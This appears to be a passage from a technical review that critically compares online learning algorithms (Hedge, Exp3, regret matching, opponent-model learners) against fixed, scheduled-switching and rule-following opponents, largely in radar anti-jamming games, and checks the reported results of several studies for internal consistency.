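Exp3 and the DQN have similar average regret at round 10,000, although Exp3 already holds 3 dB and the DQN needs another 30,000 rounds to do so. The signal level reflects the radar's current performance, while average regret includes every earlier mistake. A learner that loses 1 unit per round for 1,000 rounds and then plays perfectly still has an average regret of 0.1 at round 10,000 and 0.01 at round 100,000.

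The regret values cannot be in the units the paper defines. Costs lie between 0 and 1, and even the worst action, which copies the 6, 6, 14, 14 pattern, loses at most 60% of its sub-pulses to the jammer on average. Average regret therefore cannot exceed 0.6, but two of the learners have values of about 0.7.

The numbers are consistent if random play has a regret of about 1 on the plotted scale. A radar that picks frequencies at random has a third of its sub-pulses jammed, while one that holds 3 dB can have only about 12% jammed. Exp3's current regret would then be about 0.36 when it reaches 3 dB at round 9,000. If it fell steadily from 1 to 0.36, its average over those rounds would be 0.68, close to the reported 0.7.

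The 3 dB mark also depends on averages over trials. The best action averages 3.35 dB and random play about 2.3 dB, so the overall average could be 3 dB even if a third of the runs were no better than random. The shaded bands in the plots are confidence intervals for the mean, so they do not show how much individual runs differed. This matters particularly for Exp3, whose realised regret can vary a lot.

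### Why OME needs 8 rounds and AME 1,500

OME predicts the jammer's mix and AME does not, but this may not explain the difference in their results, because prediction is almost unnecessary against this jammer. Sending everything on 22 MHz is a best reply to all three patterns, whatever their probabilities. Once the radar has seen the all-6 and all-14 patterns, which takes fewer than four rounds on average, no other action has been a best reply to every pattern seen.

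AME is slow because Hedge moves in small steps. The radar's score is an average over four sub-pulses, so Hedge with 81 actions behaves exactly like four separate Hedge learners, each choosing among three frequencies. For a game of 10,000 rounds, the learning rate in Liu and colleagues' theorem is about 0.021. Jamming seems to remove about 65% of a sub-pulse's quality, judging from an example in which the jammer hits two of the four and the signal is 1.65 dB. Each time the jammer uses a frequency in some position, Hedge then cuts that frequency's weight there by a factor of

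$$e^{-0.021 \times 0.65/4} \approx 0.997.$$

At this pace the radar needs about 1,100 rounds to reach 3 dB, which is not far from the 1,500 reported.

At the same learning rate, OME would be about as slow as AME, because their estimates have nearly the same average. OME would need a learning rate nearly 200 times as high to reach 3 dB in 8 rounds instead of 1,500.

The theory allows OME a higher rate than AME only when OME keeps a separate strategy for each history. Each strategy starts uniform, and nearly every history would be new in the first 8 rounds, so the radar would still be playing almost at random. The result makes more sense if OME used a single strategy in this test, but then the theorems give OME and AME the same rate.

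Liu and colleagues do not report the learning rates or memory length they used, though their code is public. If OME ran at a much higher learning rate than AME, AME should be about as fast at that rate, because 22 MHz has zero extra cost in every column the opponent plays. The comparison would then show that large steps help against an easy opponent, but an alternating opponent could exploit them.

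### Which comparisons isolate a cause

An opponent-aware learner may do better because it sees the opponent's actions, because it knows something about the payoffs in advance, or because it predicts the opponent's mix. *No-Regret Learning in Unknown Games with Correlated Payoffs* (Sessa, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2019) helps show how these causes get mixed together. It reports another fixed-opponent test, in which the opponent chose uniformly among 30 actions. The test compared GP-MW, which Li and colleagues call UCB-Hedge, with Exp3.P and with Hedge given noiseless full information. Over 200 rounds on ten random tables, Hedge had the lowest average regret, followed by GP-MW and then Exp3.P. The paper also gives this result only as curves.

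The four main comparisons differ as follows.

| Comparison | Sees the opponent's actions | Knows how payoffs are related | Predicts the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWE-Hedge and OTS-Hedge, random tables | Only OTS-Hedge | Neither | Neither |
| Exp3.P and GP-MW, uniform opponent | Only GP-MW | Only GP-MW | Neither |
| Exp3 and AME, fixed jammer | Only AME | Only AME | Neither |
| AME and OME, fixed jammer | Both | Both | Only OME |

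The random-table test by Li and colleagues comes closest to isolating the value of seeing the opponent's actions, because the methods compared use the same update rule and knowing one payoff doesn't help predict another. The match is not perfect, since OTS also starts with a belief about the payoffs and explores differently. This test also has no published numbers.

Sessa and colleagues gave GP-MW the exact distribution from which they had drawn the tables. In that distribution, the correlation is 0.99 between neighbouring entries and 0.61 between entries six steps apart, so GP-MW could learn a great deal about all 900 entries from 200 rewards. Exp3.P had about seven tries per action, with noise as large as the typical payoff. Even plain Exp3's regret bound is about 202 for a game of this size with rewards between 0 and 1, which is more than the maximum possible regret of 200 over 200 rounds.

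The comparison between Exp3 and AME has the same problem, and knowledge of the payoffs could account for much of the gap. Because the radar measures the quality of each sub-pulse separately, it could run a small Exp3 learner for each of the four positions, each choosing among three frequencies, without observing the jammer's frequencies. Over 10,000 rounds, Exp3's bound would fall from 2,668 to 257, below the 419 that Liu and colleagues prove for AME. (AME's proof has a looser constant, so this does not mean that AME would do worse.) Liu and colleagues did not test such a learner, so it is hard to say how much seeing the jammer's frequencies helped.

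Seeing the opponent's actions also does not help a learner exploit a weak opponent if the learner aims for the equilibrium, as the UCB and K-learning algorithms of O'Donoghue and colleagues do. The researchers argue, without a simulation, that in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who plays scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each, these algorithms would learn to play all three actions equally often, which earns 0 on average. Exp3 would move towards always playing rock, which earns an average of 0.4 per round.

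Learners can also differ in speed for reasons unrelated to what they observe. In *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* (2005), two general-purpose learners, AIξ and FoE, both exploited a predictable opponent in matching pennies, a close relative of the matching game. Across the games tested, AIξ learned much faster, while FoE explored more thoroughly. Which did better in the long run could depend on the opponent.

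Exp3 may be a poor baseline for fixed opponents. The variants that Li and colleagues tried are designed for arbitrary opponents and do not take full advantage of fixed average payoffs. Neither central study tested Tsallis-INF, which Ito and colleagues analyse and whose regret against a stationary opponent grows only logarithmically.

The difference could be large over ten million rounds. In a typical random game with 50 actions, the best algorithms designed for actions with fixed average payoffs could keep total regret to roughly 5,000 without seeing the opponent's actions. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the regret bounds are about 125,000 for Exp3 and 18,000 for Hedge with full information. Actual regret may be well below both bounds, but part of OTS's advantage over Exp3 in this test could disappear against a better bandit algorithm.

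## Simulations against an opponent who switches on a schedule

Scheduled switching should suit a learner that models the payoffs, if it has time to learn the payoff table, because the opponent's switches don't change the payoffs. The only test of this in the two central studies is an experiment by Li and colleagues.

### The 50-round experiment

The learner chooses among ten actions and the opponent among five. The 50 payoffs come from N(0.5, 2.0), a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5. The opponent draws its actions from one mix for 50 rounds, then switches to another, so a 1,000-round game has 20 such stretches. Li and colleagues ran 100 games for each of four learners.

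| Learner | Mean reward | Negative-reward share |
|---|---|---|
| IWE-Hedge | 1.24 | 19.4% |
| OTS-Hedge | 1.55 | 2.5% |
| IWE-RM | 1.50 | 12.6% |
| OTS-RM | 1.55 | 8.8% |

In an average game, IWE-Hedge received a negative reward in 194 rounds and OTS-Hedge in 25. Li and colleagues conclude that OTS is more robust than importance weighting because it had fewer negative rewards and a higher mean reward under both update rules.

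### Estimator or update rule?

The four learners combine two estimators with two update rules, so the effect of each change can be separated.

| Change | Mean reward | Negative-reward share |
|---|---|---|
| IWE to OTS, with Hedge | +0.31 | −16.9 points |
| IWE to OTS, with regret matching | +0.05 | −3.8 points |
| Hedge to regret matching, with IWE | +0.26 | −6.8 points |
| Hedge to regret matching, with OTS | 0.00 | +6.3 points |

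Seeing the opponent's actions raises the mean reward by 25% with Hedge but by only 3% with regret matching. A learner using IWE-Hedge that cannot see the opponent's actions could still get most of the improvement, 0.26 out of 0.31, by changing its update rule. The large gain with Hedge therefore reflects a weakness of IWE-Hedge in this test as much as the value of seeing the opponent's actions.

Different learning rates may weaken the comparison between OTS-Hedge and IWE-Hedge. For ten actions and 1,000 rounds, the textbook learning rate is about 0.068 for Hedge with full information and 0.021 with importance weighting. If Li and colleagues followed the theory, OTS-Hedge's learning rate was about three times IWE-Hedge's. Regret matching has no learning rate, so its comparison avoids this problem, and the gain there is small.

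The scale of the payoffs may also matter. Hedge's guarantees assume rewards between 0 and 1, but if 2.0 is the variance, about 36% of these payoffs are below 0 and another 36% are above 1. Li and colleagues define a function that maps rewards into the range from 0 to 1, but they do not give its form for this experiment. There are two main possibilities:

- **They rescaled the payoffs.** The highest and lowest of 50 such payoffs are typically about 6.4 apart, so rescaling would make the differences between actions about six times smaller. That slows Hedge unless the learning rate rises to match. It makes no difference to the proportions that regret matching computes from a given set of payoff differences.
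- **They used the raw payoffs.** OTS clips its estimates at 1, so it could not tell a payoff of 1 from a payoff of 4. IWE-Hedge would lose the protection of the loss form, in which no estimate should exceed 1. A reward of 4 from an action with probability 0.1 would give an estimate of 1 + 3/0.1 = 31.

With these numbers, the exploration rate in IWE-RM's proof is about 0.37, so the learner would act at random in more than a third of rounds. On an average table, it could then earn at most about 1.29, even if it played perfectly in the other rounds. It earned 1.50, so it probably explored much less than the proof requires, or the table was better than average.

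### What a perfect learner would earn

Li and colleagues give no benchmark for the mean rewards, so the figures below are calculated from their description of the game. They are averages over many random tables, ignore the noise in the rewards, and assume that the opponent draws a new mix independently for each of the 20 stretches.

| Way of playing | If 2.0 is the variance | If 2.0 is the standard deviation |
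|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best single action throughout | 1.49 | 1.90 |
| Best action in each stretch | 1.61 to 1.75 | 2.08 to 2.26 |

Over the whole game, the opponent plays each of its five actions about equally often, so each of the learner's actions earns roughly the average of five payoffs. With a payoff variance of 2, these averages have a standard deviation of about 0.64. The highest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best single action earns about 0.5 + 1.54 × 0.64 = 1.49.

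Perfect tracking earns more because the opponent's mix in a single stretch is more uneven than its average over the game, so the learner's actions differ more in value. The unevenness depends on how the opponent draws its mixes. The lower figures apply if it draws five numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and divides them by their sum, and the higher ones apply if every possible mix is equally likely.

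Under the variance reading, which fits the paper's usual notation, OTS earned about 0.06 more than the best single action, between a quarter and a half of what perfect tracking would add. Under the other reading, OTS earned 0.35 less than the best single action, so its mean reward is not evidence of tracking.

Even the first result is doubtful evidence of tracking because of how the update rules work. Neither Hedge nor regret matching discounts old rounds, so after several stretches their sums mostly reflect the opponent's average behaviour. In a typical table, the best action overall earns about 0.35 more per round than the second best, and halfway through the game its lead is about 170. To overturn that lead within one stretch, the second action would have to earn about 3.5 more per round than the best, which would almost never happen with payoffs of this size. Tracking is easier in the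 first few stretches, when the sums are small, but the learner has little information about the payoffs at that point.

### One table or a hundred?

The extra 0.06 could come from chance in drawing the tables. The value of the best single action varies from table to table with a standard deviation of about 0.38. If Li and colleagues drew a new table for each of the 100 games, the average would still have a standard error of about 0.04. If they used one table for every game, its benchmark could easily be 1.1 or 1.9.

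The paper describes generating "a game matrix", which suggests a single table. The shares of rounds with negative rewards also suggest this. OTS-Hedge received a negative reward in only 2.5% of rounds. On random tables with a variance of 2, the average is about 13% for the best single action and about 11% for perfect tracking. Even a learner that knew the table and always played the action with the fewest negative payoffs would average about 7%.

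On a single table, OTS-Hedge could have achieved both its average reward and its 2.5% rate of negative rewards without following any of the opponent's switches. About two-thirds of random tables have at least one action whose five payoffs are all positive, and such an action earns 1.33 on average. A learner that found one with slightly better payoffs and stayed with it would earn about 1.55, and would receive negative rewards only while searching. A search of about 70 rounds of random play would produce 25 negative rewards.

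A single table would also limit what can be concluded from the other comparisons. OTS-Hedge and OTS-RM have the same mean reward but very different negative-reward shares, perhaps because they favoured different actions that happened to give about the same reward on that table. On another table, their mean rewards might differ, or the order of their negative-reward shares might be reversed.

The paper gives no error bars. If there were 100 tables, the error would depend on whether all the learners faced the same ones. If each learner had separate tables, the difference between two mean rewards would have a standard error of about 0.05. That is as large as the gain from OTS with regret matching, but much smaller than the gain from OTS with Hedge.

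### Three versions of the schedule

Li and colleagues describe the opponent in three different ways. In the main text, it changes its strategy every 50 rounds "based on a predefined pattern". In an appendix that defines the opponents, it changes at random every round. In the appendix with the detailed results, it changes at random every 50 rounds.

These descriptions specify different tests. If the opponent drew a new mix every round, no learner could find out the current mix in time to use it. The opponent would be equivalent to a stationary one that always plays the average mix, and no learner could expect to earn more than the best single action earns. If the opponent followed a set pattern, it might return to the same few mixes, and a learner with a model of the pattern could prepare for each change, but none of the four learners has such a model. A set pattern could also mean that all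 100 games had the same sequence of mixes. The benchmarks above fit only the third description.

The paper also has no results for UCB in this test, so readers can't tell whether the random draws in OTS add anything to ordinary optimism. The caption to the reward histograms nevertheless describes UCB learners as adapting well to a "jammer", which this game does not have. Hedge with full information is missing too, and it would have shown how much reward the learners lost while they were still learning the table.

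The most important omission is a curve of reward or regret after a switch. An average over 1,000 rounds combines the reward lost while learning the payoffs, the reward lost while recovering from switches and the reward gained from a good action that suits most mixes. A recovery time would separate these. For example, *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed baseline strategy for poker and defines recovery as the first hand after a switch at which the player's recent gain over that baseline has been positive for a set number of hands in a row.

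### A direct measure of regret after a switch

*Epistemic Social Learning* (Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) measured what learners lose in the first 100 rounds after a switch. It used twelve games, including cooperative, coordination and adversarial ones, each with three actions per player and 1,000 rounds. In each round, the learner faced one of three opponents, chosen at random. Every opponent changed its habit every 200 rounds and had a 1% chance of changing in any other round.

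Their method, ESL, is a strategy-model estimator. It keeps a small library of typical behaviours, each a distribution over actions, and a belief for each opponent about which behaviour that opponent is following. After each observed action, ESL uses Bayes' rule to shift the belief towards the behaviours that made the action likely. It updates the library more slowly, using evidence from all the opponents. ESL is given the payoff table from the start.

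The score is tracking regret, summed over the rounds within 100 rounds of a switch. The following averages cover ten runs of each game.

| Learner | Regret after switches |
|---|---|
| ESL | 163.0 |
| Online EM (relearns the behaviours from a 50-round window) | 187.1 |
| Bayesian filter with a fixed library | 203.6 |
| The same filter with a built-in expectation of switches | 207.8 |
| Opponent model with a 20-observation window | 237.5 |
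| Fictitious play (counts all past actions equally) | 251.5 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning without an explicit opponent model) | 391.2 |

Fictitious play did worse than the methods that can quickly revise their estimate of an opponent, as the theory of recovery would suggest. However, the comparison is not entirely fair. Fictitious play and the 20-observation model were set to favour the action estimated to be best less strongly than the other opponent models, which all used the same setting. These two would therefore have lost more even with equally good predictions.

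In a separate test, Shukla and colleagues kept ESL's predictions the same and changed only how strongly it acted on them. Regret fell from 158 at the standard setting to 81 at the strongest one. That improvement is larger than the gap in regret between ESL and the filter with the built-in expectation of switches. Of the four main methods, that filter had the most accurate predictions but the highest regret. A learner can therefore predict an opponent well and still adapt badly, either because it does not act strongly enough on its predictions or because its errors occur where they affect its choice of action.

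The comparison with Hedge is fairer, because Shukla and colleagues tuned both methods on one set of runs and tested them on another. ESL's regret was 86.7 and Hedge's was 116.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 48 for the difference. In tuning, both methods did best at the largest value tried, which for Hedge was a learning rate of 1, so a wider search might have improved either one. That learning rate is about 20 times the textbook rate for a game of this length, because large steps help more against an opponent who switches often than the textbook rate's long-run guarantee does.

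When the researchers hid 60% of the opponents' actions at random, ESL's regret rose from 163 to 182, still slightly below that of Online EM with every action visible. When they instead replaced 20% of the observations with a wrong action, ESL's regret rose from 163 to 177.

A further test shows that the size of a switch is a poor guide to its difficulty. The opponent began by playing its three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and changed once, after 100 rounds. A small change, to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, altered the learner's best reply in 5 of 36 cases, while a large change, to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, altered it in 26. ESL had a clear advantage only after the large change, with a regret of 20 against 32 for Online EM. After a medium-sized change, Online EM did slightly better. Li and colleagues do not report how often a new mix changed the best action in their game, and if it rarely did, even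 a learner that never adapted would do well.

The main difference from the 50-round experiment is that ESL does not have to learn the payoffs, so the results do not show how well a payoff model handles switches while it is still incomplete. The switches are also more gradual, because after each one the opponent starts with an even mix of actions and develops its new habit over 80 rounds. One of its three habits is to favour the action the learner last played. The random switches are so frequent that the 100-round windows cover about three-quarters of the game, so the score is closer to tracking regret over the whole game than to the payoff lost while recovering from an isolated switch.

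### Rock-paper-scissors with changing payoffs

*Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez, 2025) shows the effect of long memory in a game of rock-paper-scissors whose stakes change every 3,000 steps. At first, the winner gains 6 and the loser loses 6 when paper meets rock, and all other wins and losses are worth 1. In equilibrium, both players choose scissors 75% of the time and each of the other actions 12.5% of the time. At the first change, the high stakes move to rock against scissors, and the equilibrium moves to 75% paper. At the second, the high stakes move to scissors against paper, and the equilibrium moves to 75% rock.

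The score, NashConv, is the total the two players could gain if each changed to its best reply. It is zero at equilibrium. All the methods approached the first equilibrium quickly. Hedge and time-averaged replicator dynamics, a related process, slowed sharply after the first change and slowed further after the second. Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamics adjusted quickly each time.

Zhang and colleagues explain the delay with a calculation. Hedge and replicator dynamics tend to circle the equilibrium in games like this one, so researchers usually judge them by their average strategy over time. If that average has settled on the old equilibrium when the payoffs change, reducing its error to $1/(n+1)$ of the original takes $n$ times as many steps as came before the change, even if the players move to the new equilibrium at once. After 3,000 steps under the old payoffs, reducing the error to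 a tenth takes another 27,000 steps.

Under BNN dynamics, an action gains probability in proportion to how far its current reward exceeds the player's average reward, and every action loses the same fraction of its existing probability so that the total stays at one. A nearly abandoned action has little probability to lose, so it starts to return once it earns more than the average. Hedge multiplies each action's existing probability, so a nearly abandoned action takes longer to return.

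The learning algorithm based on BNN dynamics needs only the player's own rewards. It keeps the most recent ones in a buffer and compares each action's average reward there with the overall average. In a longer test with gradually changing stakes, the algorithm stayed near the moving equilibrium, while cross learning, a simple reward-based rule related to replicator dynamics, drifted away. By step 2.1 million, cross learning's NashConv was still more than a third of its possible maximum.

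Zhang and colleagues describe this as worse than random play, but the comparison means little at that step because the stakes have just returned to normal, which makes random play exactly the equilibrium. Still, the test shows that a learner that forgets old rewards can keep up with a changing game without seeing the opponent's actions.

However, this test changes the payoffs instead of using an opponent who switches on a schedule. Changing payoffs would put a learner that relies on a model of the payoffs at a disadvantage. In the gradual test, the algorithm plays against itself, so the opponent also adapts instead of following a timetable. A low NashConv also does not imply a high reward against a weak opponent.

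### Language models and a single switch

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested how quickly language models respond when an opponent changes strategy halfway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The prompt gives the model all of these payoffs and both players' past actions.

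The best-performing model took 3.7 rounds on average to recover from the switch, and ten human participants took 5.4. Both were much faster than Hedge, which needed 50 rounds in the matching game to recover from a 50-round habit. But a sudden run of defections is easier to detect than a change in a random mix that a learner must infer from noisy rewards.

Singh and colleagues contradict themselves about the result. They describe the models as rivalling or surpassing human adaptability in the abstract, but as worse than humans in the list of contributions. In the introduction, they write that the models adapt more slowly than humans, but also 24.5 rounds earlier. If the switch comes halfway through a 50-round game, 24.5 rounds is almost all of the remaining game. They also write that humans cooperated more than the models after the switch, although their figures are 62.3% for humans and 66.8%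 for the models.

Some of the reported payoffs are impossible under the stated rules. A player who cooperates in 81.4% of rounds can earn at most 3 in each of those rounds and 5 in each of the others, so their average can't exceed 3.37. The paper reports an average of 4.25 for models that cooperated at that rate against a fixed opponent. The human average against a fixed opponent, 4.12, also exceeds the maximum for the human cooperation rate, 3.43.

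Another problem is that Singh and colleagues treat a return to the earlier level of cooperation as a sign of quick adjustment when they discuss the recovery curves. If the opponent has changed from cooperating to always defecting, the best reply is to defect as well, and a player who went back to cooperating would earn 0 per round instead of 1.

In the 50-round experiment, the opponent switches on a schedule that does not depend on the learner. Between switches, however, many of the opponents respond to the learner because they follow rules such as tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, the action with the highest payoff in the current round may not be the best one overall.

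## Simulations against an opponent whose changes follow a rule

An opponent can change its behaviour every round and still be predictable. Suppose that the opponent in the matching game follows this rule:

- If the learner played its first action last round, play the second action with probability 0.8.
- If the learner played its second action last round, play the first action with probability 0.8.

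Against a learner that mixes its actions evenly, this opponent also plays each action half the time, so playing the same action every round would have earned about 0.5 per round. Hedge tends to stay near the even mixture because the opponent soon counters any action that Hedge plays more often. A learner that remembers its own last action can switch to the other one every round and earn 0.8. Over 1,000 rounds, the even mixture therefore has an expected external regret of about zero but a tracking regret of 300.

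### A jammer that copies the last ten pulses

Li and colleagues tested their learners against a jammer with a longer memory. The radar sends three sub-pulses per pulse, each on one of three frequencies, so it has 27 actions. The jammer transmits on one frequency per pulse, chosen with probability proportional to how often that frequency appeared in the radar's last ten pulses.

To reach an average external regret of 0.01, OTS-Hedge needed 3.7% as many rounds as IWE-Hedge and 31% as many as UCB-Hedge. OTS-RM needed 0.1% as many rounds as IWE-RM, 25% as many as UCB-RM, and 53% as many as OTS-Hedge. The paper does not give absolute numbers of rounds, but these ratios are enough to compare all six learners.

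| Learner | Rounds needed, relative to IWE-Hedge |
|---|---|
| IWE-RM | About 20 times as many |
| IWE-Hedge | 100% |
| UCB-Hedge | 12% |
| UCB-RM | 8% |
| OTS-Hedge | 3.7% |
| OTS-RM | 2% |

A factor of about 20 in the thousandfold gain with regret matching comes from IWE-RM being slow. The gain also depends on the target, and a stricter one would make IWE-RM look even worse because its regret bound shrinks more slowly than IWE-Hedge's.

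The opponent-aware learners also started with more information. The signal follows a known formula, so OTS and UCB only have to learn how strong an echo each of the three frequencies returns, while the IWE learners start with 27 unrelated actions.

None of these learners predicts the jammer, and a learner can have low external regret without doing so. If all three frequencies returned equally strong echoes, a radar that chose frequencies at random would have zero expected external regret from the first round, even though the jammer would hit a third of its sub-pulses. A radar that knew the rule could use one frequency for five whole pulses, then the next for five, and so on. Whenever it returned to a frequency, it would not have used that frequency in the last ten pulses, so the jammer's chance of a hit would rise from 0 to 40% over the five pulses and average 20%.

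### Two jammers that react to the last two pulses

In the 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, each radar pulse has four sub-pulses, the radar has 81 actions, and both rule-following jammers react to the radar's last two pulses. The deterministic jammer copies the frequencies in the first and third positions of each pulse. If the last two pulses were 6, 6, 14, 14 and 22, 22, 22, 6 MHz, it transmits on 6, 14, 22 and 22 MHz. The random jammer finds the two most common frequencies in those pulses and transmits throughout on the most common with probability 0.7 or the second most common with probability 0.3.

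The following are the approximate numbers of rounds each learner needed to hold an average signal of 3 dB, based on 1,000 trials.

| Learner | Deterministic jammer | Random jammer |
|---|---|---|
| OME | 1,200 | 2,200 |
| DQN | 200,000 | 1.2 million |
| AME | Never | Never |
| Exp3 | Never | Never |

At 1,000 pulses per second, OME needs about one or two seconds, while the deep Q-network needs over three minutes against the first jammer and 20 minutes against the second.

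Against the deterministic jammer, average external regret fell for all four learners. AME's fell faster than Exp3's, OME's dropped sharply at around round 600, and the DQN eventually did better than the best single action. But only OME and the DQN made progress on tracking regret, with OME's average falling to 0.1 within a few thousand rounds.

AME's external regret can fall without any improvement in its signal. A radar that plays at random loses a third of its sub-pulses to either jammer. Playing any single action throughout would lose the same share, because the jammer uses all three frequencies equally often. The radar's average external regret therefore approaches zero while its signal stays at about 2.3 dB.

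The DQN's average tracking regret against the deterministic jammer was still about 0.8 after a million rounds, which does not fit with its having held 3 dB since round 200,000. On the scale inferred for the fixed-jammer test, where random play has a regret of about 1, a radar at 3 dB has a regret of at most 0.36. For the overall average to be 0.8, the jammer would need to have hit about 85% of sub-pulses in the first 200,000 rounds, far more than the third it hits when the radar plays at random.

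### Prediction or memory?

Observing the jammer's frequencies was not enough to reach 3 dB in this test. AME used these observations and never reached it, while OME, which also used a prediction of the jammer's strategy, did. But observing the frequencies may help somewhat. In the earlier conference version, which used a three-pulse memory and 500 trials, Liu and colleagues found that AME had a better signal than Exp3 after 1,000 rounds.

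However, OME both predicts the jammer's next move and keeps a separate strategy for each history, while AME does neither. Keeping separate strategies could be enough by itself to avoid jamming. Both jammers transmit only on the frequencies of the last two pulses, so they never hit a radar that cycles through 6, 14 and 22 MHz, sending each whole pulse on one frequency. The radar can follow this cycle by remembering only its own pulses.

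A fair test would give AME and Exp3 separate strategies for each history too, but Liu and colleagues did not run one. The DQN's results give some indication of how such a test might turn out, because it succeeded against both jammers without a separate model of the jammer's rule. It took 167 times as many rounds as OME against the first jammer and 545 times as many against the second, but it also had to learn the payoffs without the formula.

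OME learns surprisingly fast. There are 6,561 possible histories, each a pair of radar pulses, and OME plays at random after any history it has not met before. If the radar's play up to round 1,200 had been roughly random, about 83% of the histories it met at that point would still be new, and the jammer would hit about 28% of sub-pulses. A 3 dB signal is possible only if the jammer hits no more than about 12%. Settling into a few patterns would reduce the number of new histories, but the rewards don't encourage this, because against the deterministic jammer 16 of the 81 actions avoid every jammed frequency after any given history, and all 16 earn the same.

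OME therefore probably used a coarser record of recent play than the full histories in the paper's definition. For example, it could have recorded just the four frequencies that the deterministic jammer copies, which have only 81 combinations. If the researchers used such a record, they gave OME part of the rule in advance, as well as the length of the jammer's memory.

### When the assumptions about the rule fail

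A radar that tracked only its last pulse could predict just two of the deterministic jammer's four frequencies. If it avoided those and lost a third of the other sub-pulses, the jammer would hit 17% of all sub-pulses, which is too many for 3 dB. Tracking a third pulse would keep the predictions correct but multiply the number of radar histories by 81.

OME also relies on the rule staying the same, because it counts all past occasions equally. Suppose the learner in the opening example has met one history 100 times, and the opponent followed it with its second action 80 times. The opponent then switches, on schedule, to a new rule that gives this action a probability of only 20%. After $m$ more visits to the same history, OME's estimate will average

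$$\hat y(\text{second action}) = \frac{80 + 0.2m}{100 + m}.$$

| Visits since the switch | OME's estimate | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 50 | 60% | 20% |
| 100 | 50% | 20% |
| 300 | 35% | 20% |
| 1,100 | 25% | 20% |

The estimate favours the wrong reply for 100 visits after the switch. Hedge's sums lengthen the delay, as they do in the matching game, so the learner starts to prefer the right reply only after about 436 visits. With 81 equally common histories, that would take about 35,000 rounds. Separate strategies updated with AME would need about 100 visits. Counting only the last 20 visits would remove all data from the old rule after 20 visits, but the estimate would typically be off by about 9 percentage points even against an opponent who never switched.

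Liu and colleagues did not test this case, since their jammers keep the same rule throughout each simulation. Li and colleagues' scheduled-switching opponent changes but does not react to the learner between switches.

OME is also limited because it values an action only by its reward in the current round. In the prisoner's dilemma that Singh and colleagues used, defection earns more than cooperation whichever action the opponent takes. Against tit-for-tat, OME would therefore learn to defect after every history and earn 1 per round, while steady cooperation would earn 3. Its average tracking regret would still approach zero. The jammers don't create this problem, because the radar can choose a pulse that avoids them completely, whatever it did before.

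### Recognising a known strategy

A learner can recover from a switch faster if it already knows the strategies the opponent might use. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) estimates how many observations are necessary to identify an opponent in a repeated game. A fixed cycle takes at least one full cycle plus one round. Estimating a random mixture of $K$ actions to within $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1-\delta$, takes a number of observations of order

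$$\frac{K \ln(K/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With two actions, the learner needs about 740 observations for a precision of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, ignoring constants. If the learner instead knows that the opponent plays its first action either 80% or 20% of the time, about six observations are typically enough to reach odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the correct rate.

For an opponent whose rule has $S$ internal states, the paper gives an estimate of order $SK$, which is too optimistic for some rules. In a game with two actions per player, an opponent might behave normally until the learner plays one particular sequence of ten actions. Such a rule needs only about 11 states, but finding the sequence could take up to 1,024 attempts.

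*Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (2024) uses a halving algorithm when the opponent follows a deterministic rule from a known list. The learner predicts whatever most of the remaining rules predict, and every mistake eliminates at least half of them. Suppose a radar knew that each of the jammer's four frequencies was a copy of one of the eight sub-pulses in the last two pulses. There are $8^4 = 4{,}096$ such rules, so the radar would make at most 12 wrong predictions. In the paper, the learner also does not know the payoffs, which adds a number of mistakes that grows with the square of the number of actions.

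### Bayesian policy reuse

In Bayesian policy reuse, the learner keeps a library of opponent strategies, a good response to each, and a record of how much each response earns against each strategy. It updates its belief about the current opponent after every interaction. In *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents*, Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues (2016) extended this method, as BPR+, to opponents who switch strategies and may use ones that are not yet in the library. They tested it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against strategies that included tit-for-tat, Bully, which always defects, and Pavlov, which cooperates only if both players chose the same action in the last round. The opponent follows one rule for a while and then changes to another, which combines the settings of the two central studies.

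BPR+ keeps its belief in every strategy above zero. Without this floor, a Bayesian learner can be as slow as Hedge. If the opponent in the matching game switches from 80% to 20% after 50 rounds, a learner without a floor needs about 50 more rounds to return to even odds between the two strategies, while a learner with a 1% floor needs about six.

The learner also has to keep exploring, because its current play can hide a switch. Suppose it has learned to defect against Bully, and the opponent changes to tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat copies the learner's defections, so the opponent's actions and the learner's rewards stay the same, and even a learner that sees those actions can't detect the change. It has to cooperate occasionally to see whether the opponent responds. With the same payoffs as before, cooperating in 5% of rounds lowers the learner's average payoff against Bully by 0.05 per round,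 but it would reveal a change to tit-for-tat after about 20 rounds, and mutual cooperation would then earn an extra 2 per round.

If the recent rewards are unlikely under every known strategy, BPR+ starts to learn a new one. It explores, counts how the opponent responds to each pair of last actions, and computes the response with the best long-run reward. Unlike OME, it can therefore learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat. But it assumes the opponent will not switch again while it learns.

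BPR+ recognises opponents from its own rewards and uses their observed actions only to learn new strategies. *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents* uses both rewards and observed behaviour for recognition, and reports more accurate detection and higher total rewards.

### Detecting a switch from actions alone

Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, use the opponent's actions, but not rewards, to detect when the opponent switches policy. Their method, OPS-DeMo, keeps a running error for each opponent policy in a library. Each round, the error rises by one minus the probability the policy gave to the observed action, and falls by an allowance for ordinary randomness. OPS-DeMo assumes the opponent is using one of these policies until that policy's error reaches a threshold, then assumes the policy with the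 lowest error instead.

The test used a 10-by-10 grid, where two predators had to catch two prey at the same time. One predator changed its target every 100 steps, and the other had to work out which prey the first was chasing. The results cover 25 runs of 1,000 episodes each.

| Method | Mean reward per episode | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| OPS-DeMo | 89.97 | 18.79 |
| PPO, trained with the switching partner | 60.14 | 53.02 |

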